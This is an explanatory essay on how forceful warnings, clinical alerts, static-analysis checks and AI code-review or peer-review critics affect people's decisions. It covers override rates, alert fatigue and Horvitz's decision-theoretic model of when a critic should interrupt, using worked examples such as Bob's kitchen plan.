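A forceful warning can also protect people who do not understand it. Two participants closed Internet Explorer's full-screen warning without reading it, then went back to the email and tried the link again. They did this four or five times before deciding that the website was broken. They were safe because closing the window was the right response.

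Forceful browser warnings also seem to work outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million warnings, found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. These figures do not show how many users would have stopped at quieter warnings.

Like Robertson and colleagues' experiment, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding pop-ups to a quieter signal. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used the medical record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the system randomly chose whether to show the clinician a pop-up. In either case, the patient summary displayed "elevated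 suicide risk score", and hovering over this opened the same message as the pop-up.

| | Pop-up and quiet signal | Quiet signal only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Medical record contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The increase from 4% to 42% overstates the effect on care. Clinicians in the pop-up group documented an assessment after only about half of their decisions to assess, compared with 11 of 12 in the other group. Some may have spoken to the patient without recording it, while others may have clicked a button just to close the box. Even so, documented assessments were more than five times as common with the pop-up. In the previous year, these clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar risk, so the quiet signal may have had no effect.

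This alert was more of a reminder than a critique, because it appeared at the start of a visit, before the clinician had done anything to criticise. Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the following 30 days, so the trial could not show whether the extra assessments helped patients.

Pop-ups can change prescriptions too. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a hospital system first ran an alert for patients with sinusitis without showing it to clinicians, then later displayed it as an interruption. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. But the study compared the interruption with no visible alert, not with a less intrusive one. It also had no randomised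 control group, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the rise.

According to the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 8 of 13 randomised trials found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies that tracked prescribing over time. Just three of the trials reported patient outcomes, and two of those found a benefit.

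A clinician who sees the suicide-risk alert knows how to ask about suicidal thoughts and may only need a reminder. Robertson and colleagues' students had to work out which formula was wrong and why, and a pop-up could interrupt that reasoning. Walsh and colleagues' pop-ups may also have benefited from appearing at the start of a visit, rather than while the clinician was working through a problem.

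### Ranking alerts by severity

A system that interrupts people only for serious errors can be forceful without interrupting them often. Paterno and colleagues studied drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals, only one of which ranked its alerts by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other.

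A rate of exactly 100% suggests clinicians may have been unable to proceed past those alerts. If so, the rate shows that the block worked, not that ranking the alerts made clinicians more attentive. The two hospitals may also differ in many other ways.

Alerts are hard to rank without agreement on what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. The experts involved thought severity depended on how much the patient would benefit from the two drugs as well as on the risk. One argued that an interaction is more severe when doctors have an easy alternative, because they then have less reason to accept the risk. But companies that compile drug interaction databases usually have to rate interactions without information about the patient.

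*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends less intrusive displays for minor interactions and suggests considering the patient's age, kidney function and other conditions. AI Consult, the Kenyan clinical critic, uses a traffic-light display to distinguish levels of concern.

### A block that delayed treatment

Severity alone does not justify a hard stop. In a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was almost a hard stop. To override this kind of alert, a doctor usually has to phone the pharmacy. The one in the trial warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect.

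Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the trial produced 342 alerts. Clinicians gave the "desired response" to 57.2% of alerts in the group with the near hard stop and 13.5% in the control group, which had the hospital's existing pharmacist intervention. After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Four delays among at most 342 near hard stops are too many to dismiss as a fluke.

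The measure of success was also flawed. The "desired response" meant not ordering the drug again within ten minutes. If a patient needed both drugs and the doctor spent half an hour trying to get past the alert, this would count as a success.

HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports Strom's conclusion that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use was blocking isotretinoin for a pregnant woman, because the drug can cause birth defects. Doctors very rarely have a good reason to prescribe it in pregnancy, but some patients evidently need warfarin and the antibiotic together, despite the risk.

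### Suggestions that fade

The writing assistant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* demanded very little attention. Sixteen employees of a large software company used it for a week and could design their own "partners", such as one that looked for missing evidence and another that challenged arguments. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag with its name and an emoji appeared beside the draft. Clicking the tag opened the suggestion. If the writer ignored the tag, it faded within 15 seconds.

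The writers left 58% of the 1,100 tags unopened, yet on average they rated the assistant 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. They could evidently tolerate a large number of tags when they were free to ignore most of them. One described the fading as "perfect because when I didn't want them, it kind of disappeared". All the writers had used AI for writing before, and no group tried a more forceful version, so the study shows that they liked this design but not that they liked it because of the fading.

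If a tag shows only which partner wants to comment, a person who leaves it unopened hasn't seen the suggestion and so hasn't rejected it. Missing the suggestion matters little if it is an extra example for an essay. But if it points out a false statement or a misplaced dishwasher, the writer or designer may never learn about the fault. Even a quiet signal can stay on the screen until the person deals with it, as a red underline does.

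Wording can also make a suggestion less forceful. The assistant phrased its suggestions as questions, which most writers liked because they felt free to decide. But one objected that a hint is little use to someone who doesn't know what is missing. A critic can leave Bob to decide whether to move the dishwasher and still state the one-metre rule plainly.

### Severity, reversibility and reliability

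A forceful critique is worth its cost only if it leads people to correct enough additional faults. Suppose the critique has a probability *p* of being right, and a forceful version raises the chance that the person corrects a real fault by *g*. If *H* is the harm that the fault would cause, *c* is the extra cost of each forceful message, and *D* is the harm done by holding up someone who was right, force is worthwhile when:

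$$pgH > c + (1-p)D$$

Suppose Bob is 30 percentage points more likely to move a badly placed dishwasher after a pop-up than after a quiet message. Moving it saves him 40 minutes of rework, but each pop-up takes two minutes more of his time than a quiet message. If *D* is negligible because he can close the box and carry on, the pop-up is worthwhile if the critic is right more than one time in six. If the fault is a misspelt word that would waste half a minute of his time, a pop-up is not worthwhile even if the critic is always right.

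Severity and reliability can therefore partly compensate for each other, but a less reliable critic has to be easier to override. With a hard stop, *D* can be as serious as *H*, as the delayed treatments showed. A block on isotretinoin in pregnancy is easier to justify because *p* is close to one. *c* is also likely to be higher than the time lost to a single message, since people who get needless alerts learn to ignore later ones.

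*g* can be negative. If a pop-up disrupts the reasoning someone needs to correct a fault, even a serious and accurate critique may work better as a quiet signal, or as a forceful one at the next natural pause. Germany's breast-screening safety net, for example, required an answer only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion.

People may also disagree about what an alert is for. The hospital administrators in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change care and improve patients' health. The study recommends matching an alert's intrusiveness to how critical the problem is and what else the clinician has to do. An administrator who looks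 only at compliance could easily leave out *c* and *D*.

A critic can become more forceful as a mistake becomes harder to undo. While Bob is still arranging the appliances, a small mark beside the dishwasher is enough. If the mark is still there when he exports the plan for the builders, a dialog box is reasonable, because they may soon be cutting pipes to fit the plan. He should still be able to export it, since he may have agreed a different arrangement with the plumber that the critic has no record of.

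## Why critiques are ignored and what ignoring them means

Suppose Bob exports his kitchen plan with the dishwasher still too far from the sink. The critic's log shows one message and no change to the plan, which could mean several things. Bob may have missed the message because another window covered it. He may have closed it unread, or read it and rejected it because the plumber had already agreed to run a longer pipe. Or he may have clicked "I'll fix this" and then forgotten.

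Many logs would record the first three as overrides and the last as a success, although the dishwasher is in the same place in all four cases. The remedies differ too. If Bob didn't see the message, it should appear nearer to where he is looking. If he closed it unread, it may have come at a bad moment, or earlier messages may have wasted his time. If he had a good reason to reject it, the critic needs information about the plumber. If he forgot to make the change, a second check before export would help.

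Professionals sometimes miss critiques or dismiss them quickly. Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak (1997), in *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems*, watched four designers of telephone menus ("for customer service, press 2") use a critic that displayed its messages in a separate window. The designers often covered the window or dragged it off the screen to make room for their work, so they sometimes missed new messages. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart "with a very specific goal", and the requested update could wait.

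People also agree with critiques and then do nothing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed warnings from a program that looks for faults in code. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. At least 1,100 of the reports led to no fix, even though someone had thought the problem worth reporting.

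### How a good detector can usually be wrong

Rejecting most critiques can be the right thing to do, even when the critic detects nearly every error. Suppose a critic checks 1,000 prescriptions, ten of which contain a serious error. It detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound prescriptions, or about 50. Doctors see about 59 alerts, of which only nine, or about 15%, are correct.

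In general, suppose a share *b* of the work contains an error, the critic detects a share *d* of those errors, and it wrongly criticises a share *f* of the sound work. The share of its critiques that are correct is:

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

The first row of the table is the example above, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| Errors per 1,000 prescriptions | Errors detected | Sound prescriptions wrongly criticised | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
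|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms makes alerts much more trustworthy, while improving detection hardly helps. The last row shows the original critic checking the work of people who make ten times as many errors. Trainees might reasonably read all its alerts while experts pay them little attention, and the critic will seem to get worse as its users improve.

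How much attention a doctor should give an alert also depends on the harm it might prevent. If checking each alert properly takes a minute, finding the nine errors takes about an hour, or six and a half minutes per error. That time is well spent if the errors could kill someone, but wasted if a pharmacist could resolve each one with a two-minute phone call. So if the alerts look alike, the doctor should check all of them in the first case and none in the second.

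Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that clinicians may be probability matching, which means acting on a signal about as often as it proves correct. Suppose nine of 60 alerts flag real errors. A doctor who accepted 15% of the alerts at random would correct one or two of the errors and needlessly change seven or eight sound prescriptions, while a doctor who recognised every false alarm would correct all nine errors with the same override rate of 85%.

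A high override rate therefore doesn't show that people are careless or that the critic is useless. With the second doctor, the critic has removed nine of the ten serious errors.

### Override rates in hospitals

Published override rates are about as high as in that example. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives a range of 49% to 96% for alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. Ancker and colleagues take that range from a 2006 review of drug safety alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates can exceed 90%.

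A system-wide average can hide large differences between alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert, where 97% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders.

The 2025 review also describes a large academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. A later assessment classed 92% as clinically insignificant, so only about four per admission were significant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which reduced alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. Even if the redesign kept all four significant alerts, about eight of the remaining twelve would still have been insignificant.

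### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often

Most writers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of them. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two explanations for it. Clinicians may have so much to sort through that they struggle to pick out the useful alerts, or they may stop responding to a particular alert as it becomes familiar. The remedy for the first problem is fewer useless alerts, while a hospital could address the second by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

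Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

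Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept any one of them. The acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder, but did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. If the extra reminders caused the decline, adding them would reduce the number that clinicians acted on. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit accepts an average of 0.6 per visit. With four, the rate would fall to 14% and the average to 0.56. But the clinicians being compared had different patients and habits, so the true effect of adding a reminder could be smaller.

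Repetition also mattered. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, which the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in a clinician's share of repeated reminders. Once a clinician had overridden a reminder, the chance of overriding a repeat was 87.9%, and for drug alerts it was 99.9%. The clinician had usually already made a decision about that patient, and the repeat gave no new reason to change it.

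Ancker and colleagues found little sign that new reminders became less effective over time. Of the six reminders with enough data, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. It was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because some patients had received the vaccine elsewhere. But six is a small sample, and in a study by Embi and Leonard that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

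The evidence on volume is mixed too. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But when one hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Some of that fall is automatic, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the average even if pharmacists pay no more attention to the rest.

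Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for doctors. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so are more likely to learn something from an alert.

Reminders also counted as "accepted" even if the clinician only opened the list of suggested orders and never clicked "accept", so some accepted reminders probably didn't change the patient's care.

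### Whether clinicians were right to override

Only someone who looks at the patient's circumstances can tell a sensible override from a dangerous one. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) separately evaluated whether the content of alerts at Erlangen University Hospital was appropriate and whether it was relevant to the patient. An alert can be appropriate but irrelevant, for example when two drugs do interact but the doctor is already monitoring the patient for the effect.

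The most worrying finding comes from a study described by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. A false alarm may therefore do more harm than wasting a few seconds, because the clinician may dismiss a correct alert along with it.

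Other records show clinicians using information that the alert did not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not. They were also less likely to override alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly.

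That pattern is hard to explain by inattention. A clinician may reasonably conclude that a patient who has taken the drug without trouble can take it again, though that conclusion may be wrong because some kinds of harm take time to appear. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, without the steady rise that growing fatigue would produce.

Sometimes nearly everyone overrides an alert because it is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that told hospital doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared if a doctor entered the process before the pharmacist had finished an earlier step. Another version appeared by accident when a clinician from outside the hospital opened the patient's record. Closing the alert was the best response in both cases, and blaming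 staff for doing so would leave the fault in place.

### Counting ignored warnings as false alarms

Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it (Sadowski et al.). This definition includes correct warnings that the developer misunderstood, but excludes incorrect ones that prompted someone to make the code clearer.

Google allowed a check to stop code from compiling only if it produced no effective false positives. Checks that commented on changes submitted for review could produce up to 10%. Programmers and reviewers could click "Not useful" on a comment, which sent a complaint to the team responsible for the check. If complaints passed the 10% limit, Google switched the check off until the team improved it. In early 2018, people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times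 a day.

These clicks leave out anyone who ignored a comment without complaining. By Google's definition, the rate of effective false positives could be well above the roughly 5% estimated from the clicks.

Even mistaken complaints could help identify what was wrong with a warning. One check warned programmers that they had passed too many values to a function that builds text messages. About once a week, someone reported that the check had miscounted. It was right every time, so making it more accurate would not have helped. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the programmers were using others. The complaints stopped once Google explained this in the warning.

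Google also found that warnings were less important in code that had been tested and reviewed. In a survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compiling to be real, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already in the company's codebase. Tests and human reviewers had removed many of the serious errors before the code was added.

A definition based on developers' reactions works well for deciding which checks annoy people, but it doesn't show when developers are wrong to ignore a warning. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, has a similar limitation. It argues that a rule that developers often ignore must either produce many false alarms or give advice that nobody can act on, but developers may also ignore good advice because they are in a hurry.

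### How often AI comments change code

AI reviewers now comment on proposed code changes at the same stage as Google's checks, and four studies have measured how often developers act on the comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied tools that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had installed, in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*.

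The other two each evaluated a tool inside a company. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) followed the software division of Beko, a home appliance maker. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool at the software company Atlassian. ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026) gives the rate at which that tool's comments led to changes.

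| Study | What counted as success | AI | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes dealt with at least part of the comment | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moved closer to the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The comment led to a code change | 38.7% | – |
| Cihan and colleagues | A developer labelled the comment "resolved" | 73.8% | – |

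Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Beko required developers to label every comment, and a developer who wanted to finish could choose "resolved" whether or not the fault had been fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of a comment that looks resolved when it isn't. A reviewer points out that a program accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. The programmer reformats the line, so the comment no longer matches the text and seems out of date, but the program behaves as before. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next change rejects zero too, but then a change elsewhere in the program causes it to be accepted again.

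Alenezi tested a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed. In artificial histories of small programs, the rule gave the wrong result in 72.9% of cases where the problem was still present. Real projects may differ, but a company that measures its critic by closed comments could be badly misled.

The measure that Zhong and colleagues used can also err in the opposite direction. They examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. In 24.0% of these cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the critique had worked although the suggestion was logged as rejected. In 28.7%, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary. In another 11.2%, someone replied that they had fixed the problem, but Zhong and colleagues found no matching change.

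Those reasons come only from suggestions that received a reply. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started got no reply. Some of these comments still led to a change, but for the rest, nobody knows whether the developer disagreed with them or never read them.

Although developers adopted a smaller share of AI suggestions than human ones, they adopted about the same number of each. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so the adoption rates imply about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Developers also received about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,000 from people. Adoption rates don't measure how serious the faults were, so they can't show whether the changes made in response to AI justified the extra reading. The adopted AI suggestions also added slightly more code and complexity than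 the adopted human ones.

Human reviewers have advantages besides accuracy. They often know the project's history, and a developer who wants a colleague's approval can't easily ignore the colleague's comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who traced incorrect AI comments partly to unwritten project knowledge and to documents outside the proposed change. More than half had given the AI instructions specific to their team or codebase. Their most common complaint was incomplete comments, which 54% said happened at least half the time.

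Presentation also affects whether developers act on critiques. Sun and colleagues found that developers acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that pointed to particular lines, but on only 0.9% to 4.2% from tools that commented on a whole file. In the most popular tool, 40% of the comments contained no specific suggestion to act on. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included example code or had been requested by a developer. The finding about requested comments fits the argument for on-request critics, although developers may also request reviews for code they already expect to change.

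Zhong and colleagues' data end in November 2025, and Sun and colleagues' data are older. AI models have improved a lot since then, so current tools probably make fewer incorrect suggestions, though that won't help with comments that developers don't read.

### What the comments cost in time

At Beko, the average time from proposing a change to closing it rose 42% after the AI reviewer was introduced, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. By contrast, Atlassian reports in *Developer productivity improved with Rovo Dev* that development cycles became 30.8% faster and human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments.

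The figures are hard to compare. The trend at Beko varied between projects, and part of the increase may come from changes in what the teams were working on. Atlassian was describing its own product, and its figure is a median, which a few very slow reviews would hardly affect. Before posting comments, Atlassian also used one model to check their facts and another to remove those that a developer couldn't act on, which may have left developers with fewer useless comments to read.

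The time until a change closes includes hours when nobody is working on it, so neither company's figure measures how much effort the comments took. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) examined the work itself by having 29 professional developers review code either alone or with a review already written for them. The written review did not save time, because developers had to check whether its comments were correct. They also concentrated on the places it mentioned and may have overlooked faults elsewhere. A reviewer who accepts every comment could therefore still miss more faults than one who works without a prewritten review.

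Useless comments may contribute to people abandoning a change. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 abandoned changes that only AI tools had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful. The study concludes that poor comments contributed to the abandonment, but figures for abandoned changes alone can't show this, because successful changes may have received equally poor comments.

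### AI feedback for peer reviewers

None of these studies of working projects randomly assigned developers to work with or without an AI critic, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. They built a critic that checked peer reviews of submitted papers for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

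The critic posted its comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, and only that reviewer and the conference's organisers could see them. Reviewers could revise the report or ignore the comments. Before the critic posted anything, one language model removed trivial points, and automated tests checked that the remaining comments were constructive and did not merely repeat the reviewer's words. The critic made no comments on 2,692 reports that it judged good enough.

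Of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6%. In the control group they revised 9.4% without feedback, so the critic probably accounts for about 17 of the 26.6 percentage points. Without a control group, it would have been easy to credit the critic with all 26.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the feedback figure excludes reports the critic judged good enough, while the control figure includes similar ones.

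Reviewers took up 17.7% of the individual comments, close to the adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found for AI code suggestions. All the comments they used were in the 27% of reports that they revised, where they took up 69% of the comments on average. People who engaged with this critic mostly found its advice worth taking. For the other 73% of reports, it is unclear from the records whether the reviewers disagreed, had no time or never opened the message. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, which suggests that lack of time was part of the reason.

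Thakkar and colleagues chose 100 pairs of original and revised reports in which the reviewer had used more than 60% of the comments. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised report in 89% of the pairs. This result covers only reviewers who took the advice seriously. The feedback did not significantly change the share of papers that the conference accepted.

Reviewers who received fewer comments used a larger share of them. Long lists may put people off, or the short lists may have contained only clear and easily corrected problems. Thakkar and colleagues did not vary list length at random, so their result can't separate the two explanations.

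### Rejected critiques that still change the work

A critique can have an effect that no measure of uptake would record. Sumner and colleagues tested a telephone-menu critic that displayed 30 messages to four designers in 90-minute sessions. The two most experienced designers saw nine of the messages and changed the design in response to only two. Judging by a log alone, the critic would seem to have done little for them.

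Yet both of the more experienced designers told Sumner and colleagues that the critic had made them think harder about their choices. They chose to break five rules and recorded their reasons for four of them in a database that the critic provided. In those four cases the critique did not change the design, but the designers left an explanation that a colleague could later read and dispute. The two less experienced designers recorded only one reason between them, about a rule that one of them thought was wrong.

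The designers also responded to critiques that had not appeared yet. One was working on a menu that already had four options, the most the guidelines allowed, and needed to add a fifth. "I'm struggling with a critic I know is going to come up," the designer said. After thinking about why the menu was so crowded, the designer decided to ask the marketing department to drop an option for printing old documents. The critiques that did appear mostly led to small changes, such as renaming an option. The only changes to what the product was supposed to do came from experienced designers who were anticipating a critique.

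Sumner and colleagues asked the designers to think aloud, which may have led them to talk about the critic more than they would otherwise have thought about it. The study had four designers, so the differences between experienced and inexperienced ones are only suggestive. But Corbett and Anderson's students also changed how they worked when they expected their tutor to interrupt.

Anticipating critiques could also do harm. The less experienced designers sometimes made changes that made no sense, just to avoid a message. They seemed to be trying to satisfy the critic instead of weighing callers' interests against those of the marketing department. In a log, these changes would look like improvements because the design would draw fewer critiques.

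The experienced designers expected that writing down a reason for breaking a rule would silence the rule for that menu, and they were annoyed when the message came back. The program could only switch a rule off for the rest of the session, so they had to choose between seeing the same message again and losing the rule for every other menu.

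## How a critic can decide whether to speak now, later or not at all

The telephone-menu critic had no way to work out whether repeating a message was worth the designer's time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to do this. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had built LookOut, which read a user's emails and estimated how likely the user was to want to arrange a meeting. It offered help only when the expected benefit outweighed the expected nuisance. A critic can use the same method by estimating how likely the person is to have made an error.

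### The threshold for speaking

Suppose Bob may have chosen a cupboard handle that doesn't match the others, or entered the wrong length for the worktop. For each error, the critic can speak or stay silent, and Bob has either made the error or not, so there are four outcomes. The table gives the utility of each as the number of minutes Bob loses, written as a negative number. Any message takes him three minutes to read, check and recover from. If he hears about an error in time, correcting the plan takes a moment. If he doesn't, changing the handle takes five minutes and replacing the worktop takes ten hours.

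| Outcome | Symbol | Handle | Worktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic speaks, Bob has made the error | $u_{SE}$ | −3 | −3 |
| Critic speaks, Bob has made no error | $u_{SN}$ | −3 | −3 |
| Critic is silent, Bob has made the error | $u_{QE}$ | −5 | −600 |
| Critic is silent, Bob has made no error | $u_{QN}$ | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that Bob has made the error, the expected utility of speaking is $p\,u_{SE} + (1-p)\,u_{SN}$, and that of silence is $p\,u_{QE} + (1-p)\,u_{QN}$. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which speaking is better:

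$$p^* = \frac{u_{QN} - u_{SN}}{(u_{QN} - u_{SN}) + (u_{SE} - u_{QE})}$$

The numerator is the loss from a needless message, and the second bracket in the denominator is what a correct message saves. The threshold is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, for the handle. For the worktop it is 3/(3 + 597), or 0.5%, so the critic should speak even if it is probably wrong.

The threshold can rise or fall when a person is busy. If Bob is concentrating so hard that a message makes him lose 13 minutes, the threshold for the worktop rises to 2.2%, and a message about the handle is never worthwhile. But Horvitz points out that a missed chance to help may do more harm when a person is rushed, which lowers the threshold. For example, if Bob is about to send the plan to the builders, he has little time left to find the error himself.

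LookOut could also ask the user a question, so it had two thresholds. Below the first it did nothing, between the two it asked whether the user wanted to schedule something, and above the second it acted without asking. A critic could ask Bob to confirm the worktop's length when it has some doubt, and propose a correction only when it is nearly certain.

### Adding the cost of delay

A critic can also hold a message until the next natural pause, when interruptions tend to cost less. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, added the cost of waiting to the calculation. They were deciding when to tell people about new emails, and their basic comparison is:

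$$\text{net value of an alert} = (\text{loss per minute of delay} \times \text{minutes saved}) - \text{cost of interrupting}$$

The time saved by alerting someone to an email depends on when they would have looked at it anyway. Similarly, even a serious error may not justify a critic's message if the person is about to notice it.

Since a program cannot be certain what the user is doing, Horvitz and colleagues average the harm of interrupting over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that Bob is browsing a catalogue, when a message would lose him one minute, and a 30% chance that he is deep in a calculation, when it would lose him ten, the expected loss is 3.7 minutes.

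Now suppose that Bob's next natural pause is ten minutes away and that a message then would take only one minute of his time. Waiting does no harm if the error is a mismatched handle. But if the worktop's length is wrong, waiting adds an expected loss of 60 minutes, because there is a one-in-ten chance that he will order the worktop before the pause.

Let *H* be the harm, in minutes, if the critic never mentions the error, and *w* the part of that harm that a message at the pause would come too late to prevent. Let $c_n$ and $c_l$ be the minutes lost to a message sent now and at the pause. Compared with silence, speaking now saves an average of $pH - c_n$ minutes, and speaking at the pause saves an average of $p(H - w) - c_l$.

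| Situation | Speak now | Speak at the pause | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, 10% likely to be wrong | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Silence |
| Handle, 50% likely to be wrong | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | Pause |
| Worktop, 10% likely to be wrong | +57 | +53 | 0 | Now |
| The same, while Bob is concentrating | +47 | +53 | 0 | Pause |

For the handle, waiting for the pause becomes better than silence at a probability of 20%. Speaking immediately is never best, because nothing gets worse during the wait. For the worktop, waiting becomes better than silence at about 0.2%, and speaking immediately becomes better than waiting at 3.3%, or at 20% if Bob is concentrating.

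These figures don't account for the chance that the critic will learn by waiting whether the handle was a mistake at all. Bob may change it himself or choose three more like it.

A critic can also collect weak doubts and send them in one message. Three doubts about handles, each 15% likely to be right, are worth 0.75 minutes each, so none justifies a one-minute interruption. Together they are worth 2.25 minutes, so a single message is worth sending if Bob can check all three in a minute and a half. Horvitz and colleagues allow for such combined alerts, but warn that adding up the values overstates the total when the messages are about the same thing.

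### Estimating what the person is doing and wants

In Horvitz and colleagues' design, a probabilistic model estimated the user's focus of attention from the calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, and keyboard and mouse activity. A separate classifier estimated how urgent each email was. One of the researchers scored 200 emails by hand, and those scores correlated with the program's at 0.9. This was a good result for one person's inbox, but it does not show that better ranking reduced disruption. According to Microsoft's *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* web page, the email program, which the company first used internally in 1998, was an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox.

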